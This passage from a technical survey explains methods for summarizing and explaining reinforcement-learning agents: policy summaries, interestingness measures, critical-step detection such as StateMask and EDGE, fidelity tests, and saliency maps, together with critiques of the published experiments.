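where w holds the weights and μ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after each choice. Lage and colleagues used an algorithm that collects all the limits implied by the policy, then repeatedly picks the trajectory that covers the most of those still missing. If places remained in the summary after that, they filled them with random trajectories.

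### Does the viewer model matter?

Lage and colleagues tested both models on three tasks. One was a 9 by 9 grid with tiles of five colours, each worth a different reward between −100 and 100. Another was a small Pac-Man maze with one food pellet and one ghost. The last was a simulation of HIV treatment, where an agent sees six blood measurements and decides whether to give each of two drugs. For each task, they selected summaries for one model and measured how well each model could recover the policy from them.

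Using the same model for selection and recovery nearly always gave the best results. The figures below show the share of correct predictions in all states outside the summary, for each of the four summaries later shown to people.

| Task | Summary selected for | Recovery by imitation | Recovery by inferring rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| HIV treatment | Inferring rewards | 0.76 | 0.91 |
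| Gridworld | Imitation | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld | Inferring rewards | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Lage and colleagues picked these summaries because they showed the pattern clearly, so the figures do not estimate the effect's average size. In Pac-Man, imitation recovered the policy more accurately than reward inference when each used its own summary. But reward inference did about as well with the imitation summary as with its own, so a mismatch between summary and method does not always matter.

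In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues looked for summaries that work under both models. They found some in Pac-Man and HIV treatment but none in the gridworld. For HIV treatment, the summary selected for inferring rewards looks like the safer choice when the viewer's model is unknown, since the lower of its two scores in the table is 0.76, compared with 0.44 for the other summary.

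People, however, predicted the agent's actions less accurately from the imitation summary than the imitation model did. In the user study, 147 participants each saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, those who saw the imitation summary got 45% right and those who saw the other got 33%, where guessing would give 25%. The difference was significant, and amounts to about one more correct answer out of nine. It may overstate the general benefit of matching, because the gap between the imitation model's scores with its own summary and with the other was much wider on these nine states (0.67 and 0.33) than over all states (0.89 and 0.76).

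In the gridworld, participants scored 38% with one summary and 37% with the other, compared with 20% for guessing. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colours. Choosing different examples cannot fully make up for viewers attending to the wrong features.

### Which model people follow

Lage and colleagues also asked participants how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% described imitation, mostly by matching the new bar charts to similar ones in the summary, and only one person described inferring a goal. In the gridworld, 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar tasks.

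Gridworld participants who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 members. Participants also gave their explanations after making their predictions, so those who happened to work out the agent's goal may have had more to say about it.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a newer study that also used grids, Narayan (2025) classified 25 learners by the explanations they gave while predicting a robot's path. Fifteen reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and they generally predicted best. Two mainly imitated earlier examples. But the examples came from a curriculum designed for learners who infer rewards, which may have encouraged reasoning about rewards. Narayan's main experiment tested whether correcting wrong examples or explaining one's own answers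 helps people learn a policy, and found no significant effect.

The model of how viewers predict the agent's behaviour should therefore fit the task. Viewers may plausibly infer rewards when goals and penalties are visible on the screen, and rely on imitation when they see only measurements. Before building the final summary, an inspector can check which model fits by asking a few people how they made their predictions.

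The program can also update its model of the viewer during the session. In a study with 206 participants, Lee and colleagues compared a fixed series of examples with an adaptive version that tested viewers, estimated what they had misunderstood and chose further examples and tests to correct it. Both versions had the same median number of examples and tests. Viewers taught with the adaptive version predicted paths that lost 43% less reward, relative to the robot's best path, than those predicted by viewers of the fixed series. A third version, with tests and corrections but no further examples, did not differ significantly from either. The adaptive version changed several things at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to better selection alone. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between versions, which suggests that an inspector should not rely on such ratings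 to choose a method. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues this work with a fully Bayesian method for choosing examples.

Examples that teach well may not be typical. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people behave differently when demonstrating a task than when performing it, and that standard algorithms infer rewards better from the demonstrations. Likewise, a summary selected for teaching can convey an agent's goals well while giving a poor idea of its usual behaviour.

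### Common and rare, certain and uncertain moments

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, selected moments by several properties, which they call interestingness elements:

- **Frequent and infrequent situations** are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
- **Certain and uncertain decisions** depend on how evenly the agent spread its choices over the actions. The measure is the entropy divided by its maximum, so with four actions it is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 0.5 if it split its choices equally between two.
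- **Value peaks and dips** are states whose value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that the agent reached directly from them.
- **Sequences** are likely paths from a dip to a peak, which show how the agent gets out of trouble.

The published formula for the likelihood of a sequence adds the probabilities of its steps. An implementation should multiply them instead, because a sum favours long sequences.

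When a summary is full, the program considers the existing clips together with the new one and drops one, so that the remaining set has the highest value of

$$\max_{i,j} d(s_i,s_j)\times\min_{i,j} d(s_i,s_j)$$

where d is the distance between two states. One pair of identical states makes the whole product zero. In the experiment, d was the difference in game score, so the rule favoured clips from different stages of the game, whether or not they showed different situations.

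Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. The first played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second saw cars from too far away, became overcautious and often ran out of moves. The third had such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never jumped onto a log and never got past level 1.

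The analysis covered 77 participants, who each saw six of eleven kinds of summary. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. Participants marked where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice, then rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with the agents' records on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the greatest possible difference. In the table below, the first two numeric columns average the results over agents, and the other two measure how well viewers judged the agents relative to each other.

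| Clips shown | Where it spends time | Where it needs practice | Reaches high levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Certain | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Peaks | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
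| Dips | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Peaks and dips | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One of each of the six kinds | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The practice column leaves out the agent that feared water because the study measured the need for practice by deaths in each region. This agent's weakness was the river, but it never died there, so a viewer who correctly identified the problem would have been marked wrong.

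A mixture of frequent and infrequent situations did well on three of the four questions and was clearly the best for finding weak spots. Frequent situations alone gave viewers an accurate idea of which agents reached high levels but a badly wrong one of which needed help, and infrequent situations alone did the opposite. A single sequence did surprisingly well, considering it was only one clip. Each kind of summary received only 36 to 50 sets of answers, and the distances have no margins of error, so small differences in the table mean little.

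Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that showing all six kinds together confuses people. The table supports this for the question about levels, but the summary with all six kinds was among the best for showing where agents spend their time. Half of its clips showed infrequent situations, uncertain decisions or dips but were not labelled as such, which may have made the agents look worse than they were. Labels such as "happens in 1 game out of 50" might prevent this. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding short descriptions, but did not test them.

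Sequeira and Gervasio measured certainty by counting actions from training as well as from the finished agent, so a state in which the agent experimented early on can look uncertain even if the agent now always acts the same way there. An inspector who wants to know about the finished agent should count only the actions it took after training.

### Extending the measures to deep agents

Counting visits worked in Frogger because the agents saw only four features with six possible values each, which gives at most 1,296 states. An agent that sees full screens may rarely see the same one twice, so *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) replaced the counts with measures from the agent's networks.

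| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Value | State value, rescaled across all recorded states |
| Confidence | One minus twice the evenness of the action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the state value is rising or falling |
| Incongruity | Reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous state |
| Riskiness | Best minus worst Q-value or, for a policy network, the gap between the two highest action probabilities |
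| Stochasticity | Spread of the predicted returns, if the network outputs a distribution |
| Familiarity | Agreement among several models that predict the next state |

Few agents provide everything these measures need. Sequeira and Gervasio tested three agents, and only the one controlling a hopping robot supported all seven measures.

The version of riskiness for policy networks measures how strongly the agent prefers its first choice, so it can be misleading about danger. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is −0.27 at the earlier junction A, where one of four moves leads into a ghost, but almost exactly 1 at junction B, where only one move gains anything and the others do no harm. An inspector looking for dangerous states should estimate the Q-values instead.

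Sequeira and Gervasio also used the measures to group whole trajectories. They recorded 1,000 trajectories of a Breakout agent, each ending when the agent lost a life, and averaged each measure over the trajectory. Clustering these averages gave five groups, containing 451, 226, 190, 70 and 63 trajectories. The largest group contained mostly early failures with low scores. In the group of 70, the agent broke through the sides of the wall and let the ball destroy the bricks from above.

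An inspector could watch one trajectory from each group and use the group sizes to judge how common each pattern is. But all the trajectories in the group of 70 had the same score and length, as did those in the group of 63, so each group probably consisted of near-copies that almost any clustering method would have put together. A standard criterion favoured 14 groups, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five because the sizes were better balanced. They did not test whether the groups help people understand the agent.

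### Matching the criterion to the question

To learn what an agent normally does, an inspector should start with frequent situations, or with one trajectory from each large cluster. Text can cover more play than clips can. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of *From Actions to Words*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to write summaries from descriptions of 50 complete episodes. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but the text did not make participants significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent. The preference is a reason to add text to the clips, but it does not show that text alone is enough.

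Selection by reconstruction is meant to help people predict what the agent will do in new states. It requires the most preparation, because the inspector needs a model of the viewer and, for inferring rewards, a list of features the viewer can see. If this is impractical, showing one state from each of many clusters is a reasonable substitute, provided the clusters cover all recorded states and not just the critical ones. With either method, the test states should be a random sample of the situations in which people will rely on the agent.

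To show an agent's limits, a summary should include infrequent situations, uncertain decisions and dips in estimated value, alongside frequent situations so that the viewer can judge how typical they are. Most of these measures rely on the agent's own estimates, so the summary should also include recorded failures, whatever their scores.

Once the clips suggest a specific fault, more clips add little, and the inspector should measure the fault instead. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes and gives it a number that can be compared between policies. One such number would be how often the Ms. Pac-Man agent heads for food near a dangerous ghost.

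## Finding the steps that decided an episode's outcome

Most of the scores described so far come from the agent's own Q-values or action probabilities, so they can fail where the agent misjudges its situation. Other methods learn which steps matter from episode results. Some look for the steps that best predict an episode's final reward, while others replace the agent's actions at certain steps and check whether the reward changes. Saulières separates explanations of one sequence of play from explanations of a whole policy and explanations of a single action.

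Suppose an agent walks through a corridor for 20 steps. At step 12 the corridor forks four ways, and only one exit leads to a reward of 1. The trained agent always takes that exit. At the other 19 steps, any of its four actions moves it forward. Replacing the agent's choice at the fork with a random action lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.25, while a random action at any other step does not change it. The state value can't be used to find the fork, because without discounting it is 1 at every step of a successful episode.

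### Predicting the result from a recording

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), work from recorded episodes with their states, actions and final rewards, and need no access to the agent's network. A recurrent neural network reads each episode and produces, for every step, a list of numbers that summarises the play up to that point. A Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, then gives each step a score f. Its kernel combines the similarity of two steps with the similarity of the episodes they come from:

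$$k=\alpha_t^2\,k_t(h,h')+\alpha_e^2\,k_e(e,e')$$

Here h and h′ are the summaries of the two steps, e and e′ are the summaries of their episodes, and the two α set how much each similarity counts. The model predicts the final reward as a weighted sum of the scores:

$$y=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_Tf_T+\varepsilon$$

A step's weight is its importance. The weights are the same for every episode, so each applies to a step number, whatever the situation at that step. This works in the corridor as long as the fork is always at step 12, but not if the corridor's length varies. Guo and colleagues therefore describe two ways to get importance scores for a single episode. One adds the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones, and the other replaces the fixed weights with weights from a small network.

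A more basic problem is that a step can predict the result without having decided it. If the corridor agent always succeeds, every episode has the same reward and the model has nothing to learn. If it succeeds 60% of the time, its choice at step 12 and its position at every later step predict the reward equally well, so the model could put the weight on any of them. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position, but the moves that put it there came earlier.

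Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, do without the actions as well. Their Deep State Identifier needs only video and the return of each episode. One network learns to predict the return from the frames. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a number m between 0 and 1, and the frame is dimmed accordingly before the first network sees it. The detector minimises

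$$\lambda_s E(s\circ m)+\lambda_r\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_v E(s\circ(1-m))$$

where s is the video and E is the error of the predicted return. The first term keeps the frames that the prediction needs, and the second keeps their number small. The third rewards the detector if the prediction fails on the frames it left out, so that it does not overlook useful ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a grid of rooms, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. Measured against the steps they had labelled critical, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed steps and false alarms, was 80.3%, compared with 69.0% when it used only the first term. Its average confidence was 81% for steps next to opening a door with the key in hand, and 67% for the same action without the key, so it had learned that an action's importance depends on what came before.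 But ordinary steps still averaged 54%, so the ranking of steps is more informative than the confidence values.

The same design can compare two agents. Liu and colleagues trained the first network to recognise which of two agents had produced a video. Both agents reached the ball, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key, and the detector's confidence was highest for the steps inside that room. An inspector with footage of an old and a new version of an agent can use this method to find where they differ.

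Like EDGE, the detector may mark steps that reveal the result without deciding it. If the video shows the score, the last frame could be enough to predict the return. An inspector should cover the score before training and treat the marked steps as candidates to be tested by changing the actions taken there.

### Training a mask that replaces actions

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The mask is trained to replace as many actions as it can without changing the agent's average total reward. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the important ones.

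If η stands for the expected total reward, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \left|\eta(\text{masked agent})-\eta(\text{original agent})\right|$$

where θ are the weights of the mask network. A mask that never replaces anything would meet this objective perfectly, so the training also includes a bonus w for replacing actions. The training loop runs as follows:

1. The original agent plays 500 games, and its average discounted reward becomes the target.
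2. At each step of new games, the mask network gives a probability of replacing the action, and the program draws a yes or no from it.
3. On a yes, the program picks at random from the actions that the agent did not choose. In the corridor, this would cut the reward at the fork to 0, not 0.25.
4. The program records the state, the mask's decision, the reward and the next state.
5. PPO updates the mask network, pushing the masked agent's reward up if it is too low and down if it is too high.
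6. The program adjusts the multiplier that controls this direction, and the loop repeats from step 2.

Switching direction whenever the reward crosses the target could make the reward swing back and forth, so Cheng and colleagues limit each update. If the original agent scores 10 and the masked agent 8, the next version has to score between 8 and 12. They prove that the gap between the two agents' scores never grows under this rule. Their program only approximates the bounds in the proof, but the gap still shrank steadily in their experiments.

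After training, a state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there. The method needs a simulator and the agent's actions in given states, but no Q-values. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.2% on average. The largest difference was 15.0%, in the card game DouDizhu. The bonus w was zero in five of the games, so training did not encourage the mask to make harmless replacements. At steps where replacement is harmless, the mask's probability of keeping the action may therefore reflect little more than the network's initialization. The mask still learns to avoid replacements that reduce the reward, so the top of the importance ranking is more reliable than the bottom.

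In a game of StarCraft II, the mask treated the early steps as important, when the agent built up its economy and army, and the last steps as unimportant. By the last steps, the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would attack the remaining buildings without orders. A model that predicts the result could easily have chosen the last steps instead, since they show who is winning.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the objective by assuming that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, so the masked agent cannot outscore the original. The mask then only has to maximise the reward plus a bonus α for each replaced action. This cut training time by an average of 16.8%, with similar fidelity.

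The assumption fails for an agent that makes systematic mistakes. If the corridor agent always took a wrong exit, its reward would be 0, and a random choice among the other three would raise it to a third on average. The simplified mask would therefore replace that action and label the fork unimportant. The original mask would keep the action, because a higher reward also counts as a change. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found in 2023 that maximising the reward gave lower fidelity for poorly trained agents. An inspector looking for mistakes should use the original objective.

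StateMask explains one agent at a time, even in games with several agents. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends it to groups of agents that share the results from their masks.

### Agents that pay to act

The bonus in RICE has a counterpart in lazy MDPs, which Jacq, Ferret, Pietquin and Geist introduced in 2022. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and rules for what happens next. In the lazy version, a default policy controls the agent unless the agent decides to take over, and each step in control costs a fixed amount c. Taking over is worthwhile if

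$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{default}}\,Q(s,a)>c$$

where the Q-values include the cost of later interventions. The left-hand side is the lazy gap. If the default policy acts at random in the corridor and c is 0.1, the agent takes over only at the fork and finishes with 0.9. Taking over at all 20 steps would leave it with −1. If c were above 0.75, it would never act.

Penalising the agent for each step it controls and rewarding it for each step it leaves to the default policy favour the same behaviour if all episodes are equally long. The agent in a lazy MDP learns when to act and which actions to take at the same time, so its critical steps are those of a new agent and cannot replace an inspection of an existing one. Lazy MDPs are more useful when someone is still designing the agent and has a sensible default, such as a car's existing cruise control. Each intervention then marks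 a step where the agent's estimated return from acting exceeds that of the default by more than c.

One can still compute the lazy gap for an existing agent from its ordinary Q-values. With a random default, the gap is the best-minus-average score that Huang and colleagues used. Cheng and colleagues included this score as a baseline in their tests of StateMask.

### The fidelity test

If the marked steps really decided the result, random actions at those steps should change it more than random actions elsewhere. Guo and colleagues turned this into a test. From the steps ranked highest, they take the longest unbroken run, replay the recorded actions up to its start, take random actions until its end and let the agent finish the game. In the form that Cheng and colleagues use, the score is

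$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

where d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the run and L the length of the episode. A higher score means higher fidelity. Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their best scores are the lowest.

In the corridor, a run of four steps that includes the fork changes the reward by 0.75 on average and scores 1.32. The fork alone scores 2.71, because it causes the same change with a quarter of the steps. Only four of the 17 possible four-step runs include the fork, so a randomly chosen run changes the reward by about 0.18 on average. An inspector needs this comparison with random runs most, but the main fidelity comparisons in both papers compare explanation methods with each other.

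The score can favour a short run over a longer one that affects the reward more. A single step whose replay lowers the reward by 0.2 scores 1.39, slightly more than the four-step run whose replay lowers it by 0.75. Methods whose top steps are scattered get shorter runs than methods whose top steps are adjacent, so it is fairer to give every method a run of the same length. The logarithm is undefined if a replay leaves the reward unchanged, so the inspector should average d over many replays before taking it, as Cheng and colleagues did for RICE.

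StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games. It has a built-in advantage, since its training and the test both use random actions to measure importance. A related experiment better shows how large the differences are. Cheng and colleagues had the agents play 500 games with random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked most important. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points.

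| Game | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (running past a blocker) | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| Breakthrough (a board game) | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |

StateMask ranks first in every environment, but its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is small compared with the variation between runs. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, three of the four methods had nearly the same effect when the share of random steps rose to 30%.

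Cheng and colleagues attribute the state-value column to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues' critical states, but both methods compare the Q-values of different actions, so this column does not test them. A high state value may mean that the agent has almost won, which would explain why random actions at those steps did no harm in Pong. The lazy gap is a fairer stand-in for the earlier methods. It did much better than state value in Pong but still fell far short of StateMask. One likely reason is that it is computed for one action at a time, and a single wrong move in Pong is easy to correct.

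EDGE's results depend heavily on the setup. In their own experiment, Guo and colleagues randomised the 30 steps that were most often critical, which cut the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 35.1 points, compared with 2.6 in the table. Even in that experiment, EDGE was clearly ahead only in Pong, where it cut the win rate by 65.5 points and the next best method cut it by 30.3. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the next best method cut it by 33.9 points.

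Liu and colleagues found that taking random actions at 30 randomly chosen steps in Pong cut the win rate by about 55 percentage points. Doing so at the 30 steps that their Deep State Identifier ranked highest cut it by 77.7 points, or by 85.9 if the detector had learned from several agents. The 65.5 points for EDGE in Guo and colleagues' test is only about 10 points above this random baseline, and the other methods they tested, at 20 to 30 points, appear to do worse than random choice. The two groups may have used different agents, so the comparison is only approximate.

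On agents not seen in training, the Deep State Identifier did worse than the random baseline if its detector had been trained on only one agent. The steps that detector picked cut the win rate by 31 to 40 points, while random steps cut it by 50 to 63. Steps picked by a detector trained on several agents cut it by 77 to 85 points. A detector trained on one version of an agent therefore needs to be tested again before it is reused on the next version.

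None of these figures show that the marked steps help people. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shootout and asked which of four explanations best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did. The participants did not have to predict what the agent would do. An explanation that matches intuition may not teach the viewer anything, and it could even hide that the agent plays unexpectedly.

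### Steps that back each other up or cancel out

Suppose the agent needs a key and passes two places where it can pick one up. It takes the key at the first place, and would take it at the second if it had missed the first. If its actions are random at only one of the places, it still gets the key. If they are random at both, and one action in four picks up the key, it ends up without the key 56% of the time. Both places would therefore seem unimportant in a test that randomises one step at a time. A mask can replace the agent's actions with random ones at either place without losing the key, but not at both, so it will probably mark just one as important, and chance may decide which.

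The fidelity test randomises only one unbroken run of steps, so it would not reveal the problem if the two places were far apart. Guo and colleagues mention using several runs as a possible improvement. An inspector could test all 190 pairs of steps in a 20-step episode. For longer episodes, it makes more sense to group the steps by situation first and then test pairs of groups.

Good and bad decisions can also cancel out. Suppose an episode has two forks. At the first, the agent's exit gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. At the second, the agent's exit gives 0 and the others each give 1. If the mask replaces both actions, the agent loses 1 at the first fork and gains 1 at the second, so its total reward stays the same. The mask would mark both forks as unimportant, and the inspector would miss the mistake at the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation within a single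 episode. Because the objective averages over episodes, losses in some games could also offset gains in others.

Randomising the actions in one short run of steps at a time finds decisions that cancel out, but not decisions that back each other up. To find those, an inspector should also randomise several runs together. The fidelity score drops the sign of each change in reward, even though a rise after random actions points directly to a mistake.

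### Restarting training from the marked steps

If the mask finds steps that matter, extra practice there should improve the agent, and RICE tests this. In some training episodes, it runs the agent and then restarts the simulator from the state the mask rates most critical. The other episodes begin at the normal start. RICE continues training the agent with PPO, adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

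The key comparison is with restarts from randomly chosen states the agent had visited, because the two versions are otherwise trained the same way. The table shows the final reward or, for malware, the percentage of altered programs that evade a detector.

| Task | Before | Restarts from random states | Restarts from states the mask chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
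| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware mutation | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

For the two robots, random restarts produced most of the improvement, so the choice of state made little difference. In driving, random restarts produced only about a fifth of it. Driving and network defence are the best evidence that the mask finds useful states, because the differences there are large compared with the variation between runs. The malware result is less certain.

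Restarting only from critical states can lower an agent's reward. The driving agent's reward fell from 10.3 to 7.6 with the earlier StateMask procedure, which restarted only from those states. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and found that results were usually best when a quarter or a half of restarts were from critical states. The method also needs a starting agent that already reaches most of the states a good agent would visit.

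A state can matter for the result without being worth practising. The successful corridor agent already takes the right exit, so restarting it at the fork would teach it nothing. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out states where the agent has already settled on the best action. The remaining steps would also be more interesting to an inspector, since they affect the outcome and the agent could still do better at them.

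### Decisive steps in language-model agents

In each turn of a task, a language-model agent reads the conversation so far, writes a response that may call a tool such as a search engine or a database, and then receives the result. The whole response counts as one action. Replacing a response with random words would ruin almost any episode and make every step look critical, so researchers usually compare it with other responses the agent might have written.

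In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) treat a moment as one call to the model, with everything before it as context, and look for the calls worth training. A mixture of successes and failures after a call does not show that the call is worth training, because a later event may cause the difference. In one group of test runs, the agent correctly declined to act every time, yet the reward varied between 0 and 1.

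They therefore split the variation in reward into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z\mid x)=\operatorname{Var}_a Q(x,a)+\mathbb E_a\operatorname{Var}(z\mid x,a)$$

Here x is the context, a is the response, z is a reward for this part of the task, and Q(x, a) is the average reward after that response. The first part of the variance is the importance score, which measures how much the choice of response matters. The second part is noise from later events. Suppose a call has four equally likely responses. If two always succeed and two always fail, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it comes from the choice. If each succeeds half the time, the total is still 0.25, but the choice has no effect.

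To estimate the two parts, Chen and colleagues hold the context fixed, sample several responses, and rerun the rest of the interaction several times after each. The average outcomes will differ by chance even if the responses are equally good, so the estimate needs a correction. With a noise variance of 0.25 and five reruns per response, chance adds 0.05 to the variance of the averages, more than any importance score in their main experiment.

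Before a call enters the ranking, the reward z must also capture how the response affects success in the whole task, and there must be room for improvement over a reference model.

The main experiment used Google's Gemma 4 model on two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. In one, a tool the agent needs is missing at first; in the other, the user leaves out a necessary detail. In both, the agent should hold back at the first call (the decision) and act at the next (the recovery), once it has what it needs. Chen and colleagues computed the importance of both calls, then trained the model on each separately.

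| Task and trained call | Importance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, recovery | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool, decision | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing detail, decision | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing detail, recovery | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both tasks, training on the higher-scoring call worked better. This is modest support for the score, because guessing would have picked the better call in both tasks one time in four. The accuracies for the higher-scoring calls are averages of four training runs, while those for the lower-scoring calls come from single runs. In the missing-detail task, the difference was about six of 200 test questions. The score also predicted the size of the gain poorly, since the highest score went with a gain of 3.8 points and the second highest with a gain of 14.3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that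 the experiment tests only which call to choose.

Like Shen and colleagues' measure for web-search agents, this score counts only responses the agent is likely to give. The successful corridor agent always makes the same choice at the fork, so the variance there is zero and Critical-State RL would not identify the fork as important, although StateMask would mark it as the most important step.

Other recent methods combine these ideas. According to Chen and colleagues, PivotRL keeps the states where a model's average reward is low but its attempts vary in success. LOTAPO measures the effect of replacing one turn and its search result with a fixed placeholder. Critical Step Optimization looks for suspicious steps in failed episodes, substitutes a better response from an expert and checks whether the agent then succeeds.

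Critical Step Optimization comes closest to what an inspector would do after a failure. Even without an expert, the inspector can restart the failed episode after each call and let the agent finish it several times. With 20 calls and 25 attempts from each, this takes 500 partial runs. If the agent succeeds in 15 of 25 attempts after call 7 but only one of 25 after call 8, the inspector can first examine the response at call 8 and the tool result that followed it. To separate their effects, the inspector can keep the response and rerun only the tool.

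## Turning selected moments into an explanation of a decision

A clip shows what an agent did but not why. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction, with a row of dots and a dangerous ghost to the left and an empty corridor to the right. She goes left, eats four dots and turns back just ahead of the ghost. One viewer may think the agent overlooked the ghost and was lucky, while another may think it timed the move well, and the clip is consistent with both explanations.

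DRL-Monitor adds similar snapshots from training, which show that the agent has made such moves before but not what led to them. Other researchers have added the rewards the agent expected, the outcome of another action, the recorded behaviour behind a decision, maps of the image regions the network used, or a written summary.

### Preparing the clip

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) addressed most of the practical choices in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, where they made HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries for deep Q-networks playing Ms. Pac-Man. They showed five moments for each agent, each including the ten states before and the ten after a key state. The agent chooses an action every four frames, so a clip has 84 frames and lasts 2.8 seconds at 30 frames a second. One second of black screen separates the clips so that viewers don't mistake a cut for continuous play. To avoid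 near-duplicates, they compared 1,000 random states with each other and rejected any new state that was closer to an already chosen one than 97% of those pairs were to each other.

Viewers in a pilot study complained about flicker, which occurred because the game does not draw every object in every frame. Huber and colleagues therefore combined each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel. This reduced the flicker, but red pellets sometimes showed through blue ghosts. An inspector who uses this method should tell viewers about such artefacts, which they may mistake for part of the game.

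The ten states after the key moment cover only two-thirds of a second at the console's normal speed. If the ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man one second after she turns back, the clip ends before the capture and appears to show an escape. Letting the clip run until the consequence is visible, or stating the consequence in a caption, is safer.

Huber and colleagues also covered the score, because they wanted people to judge the agents by their play. This makes sense when testing viewers, but someone trying to understand a single decision may still need to know how many lives are left, because the agent can't collect any more points after losing the last one.

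A caption should state how often the situation occurred and how often the agent made a particular choice in it, for example, "The agent met dots and a dangerous ghost on the same side 40 times in 50 games, and went towards the dots 31 times." The inspector has to define the situation precisely enough for a program to count it, which also keeps the inspector from changing the definition to fit the clip.

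### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the network's output. Huber and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

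$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^+}\,R_k$$

where R is a neuron's relevance, a its activation and w the weight of a connection. The plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its inputs contribute 6, 3, 1 and −4, the first three receive 6, 3 and 1, and the last receives nothing. Between the network's layers of image filters, Huber and colleagues instead passed the full 10 to the largest contributor. Their maps therefore light up a small area, usually around Ms. Pac-Man, where the basic rule lights up much of the maze.

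Because the map drops negative contributions, the ghost at the junction appears dark whether it lowered the Q-value of going left or the network ignored it. A dark ghost is therefore no evidence that the agent overlooked it.

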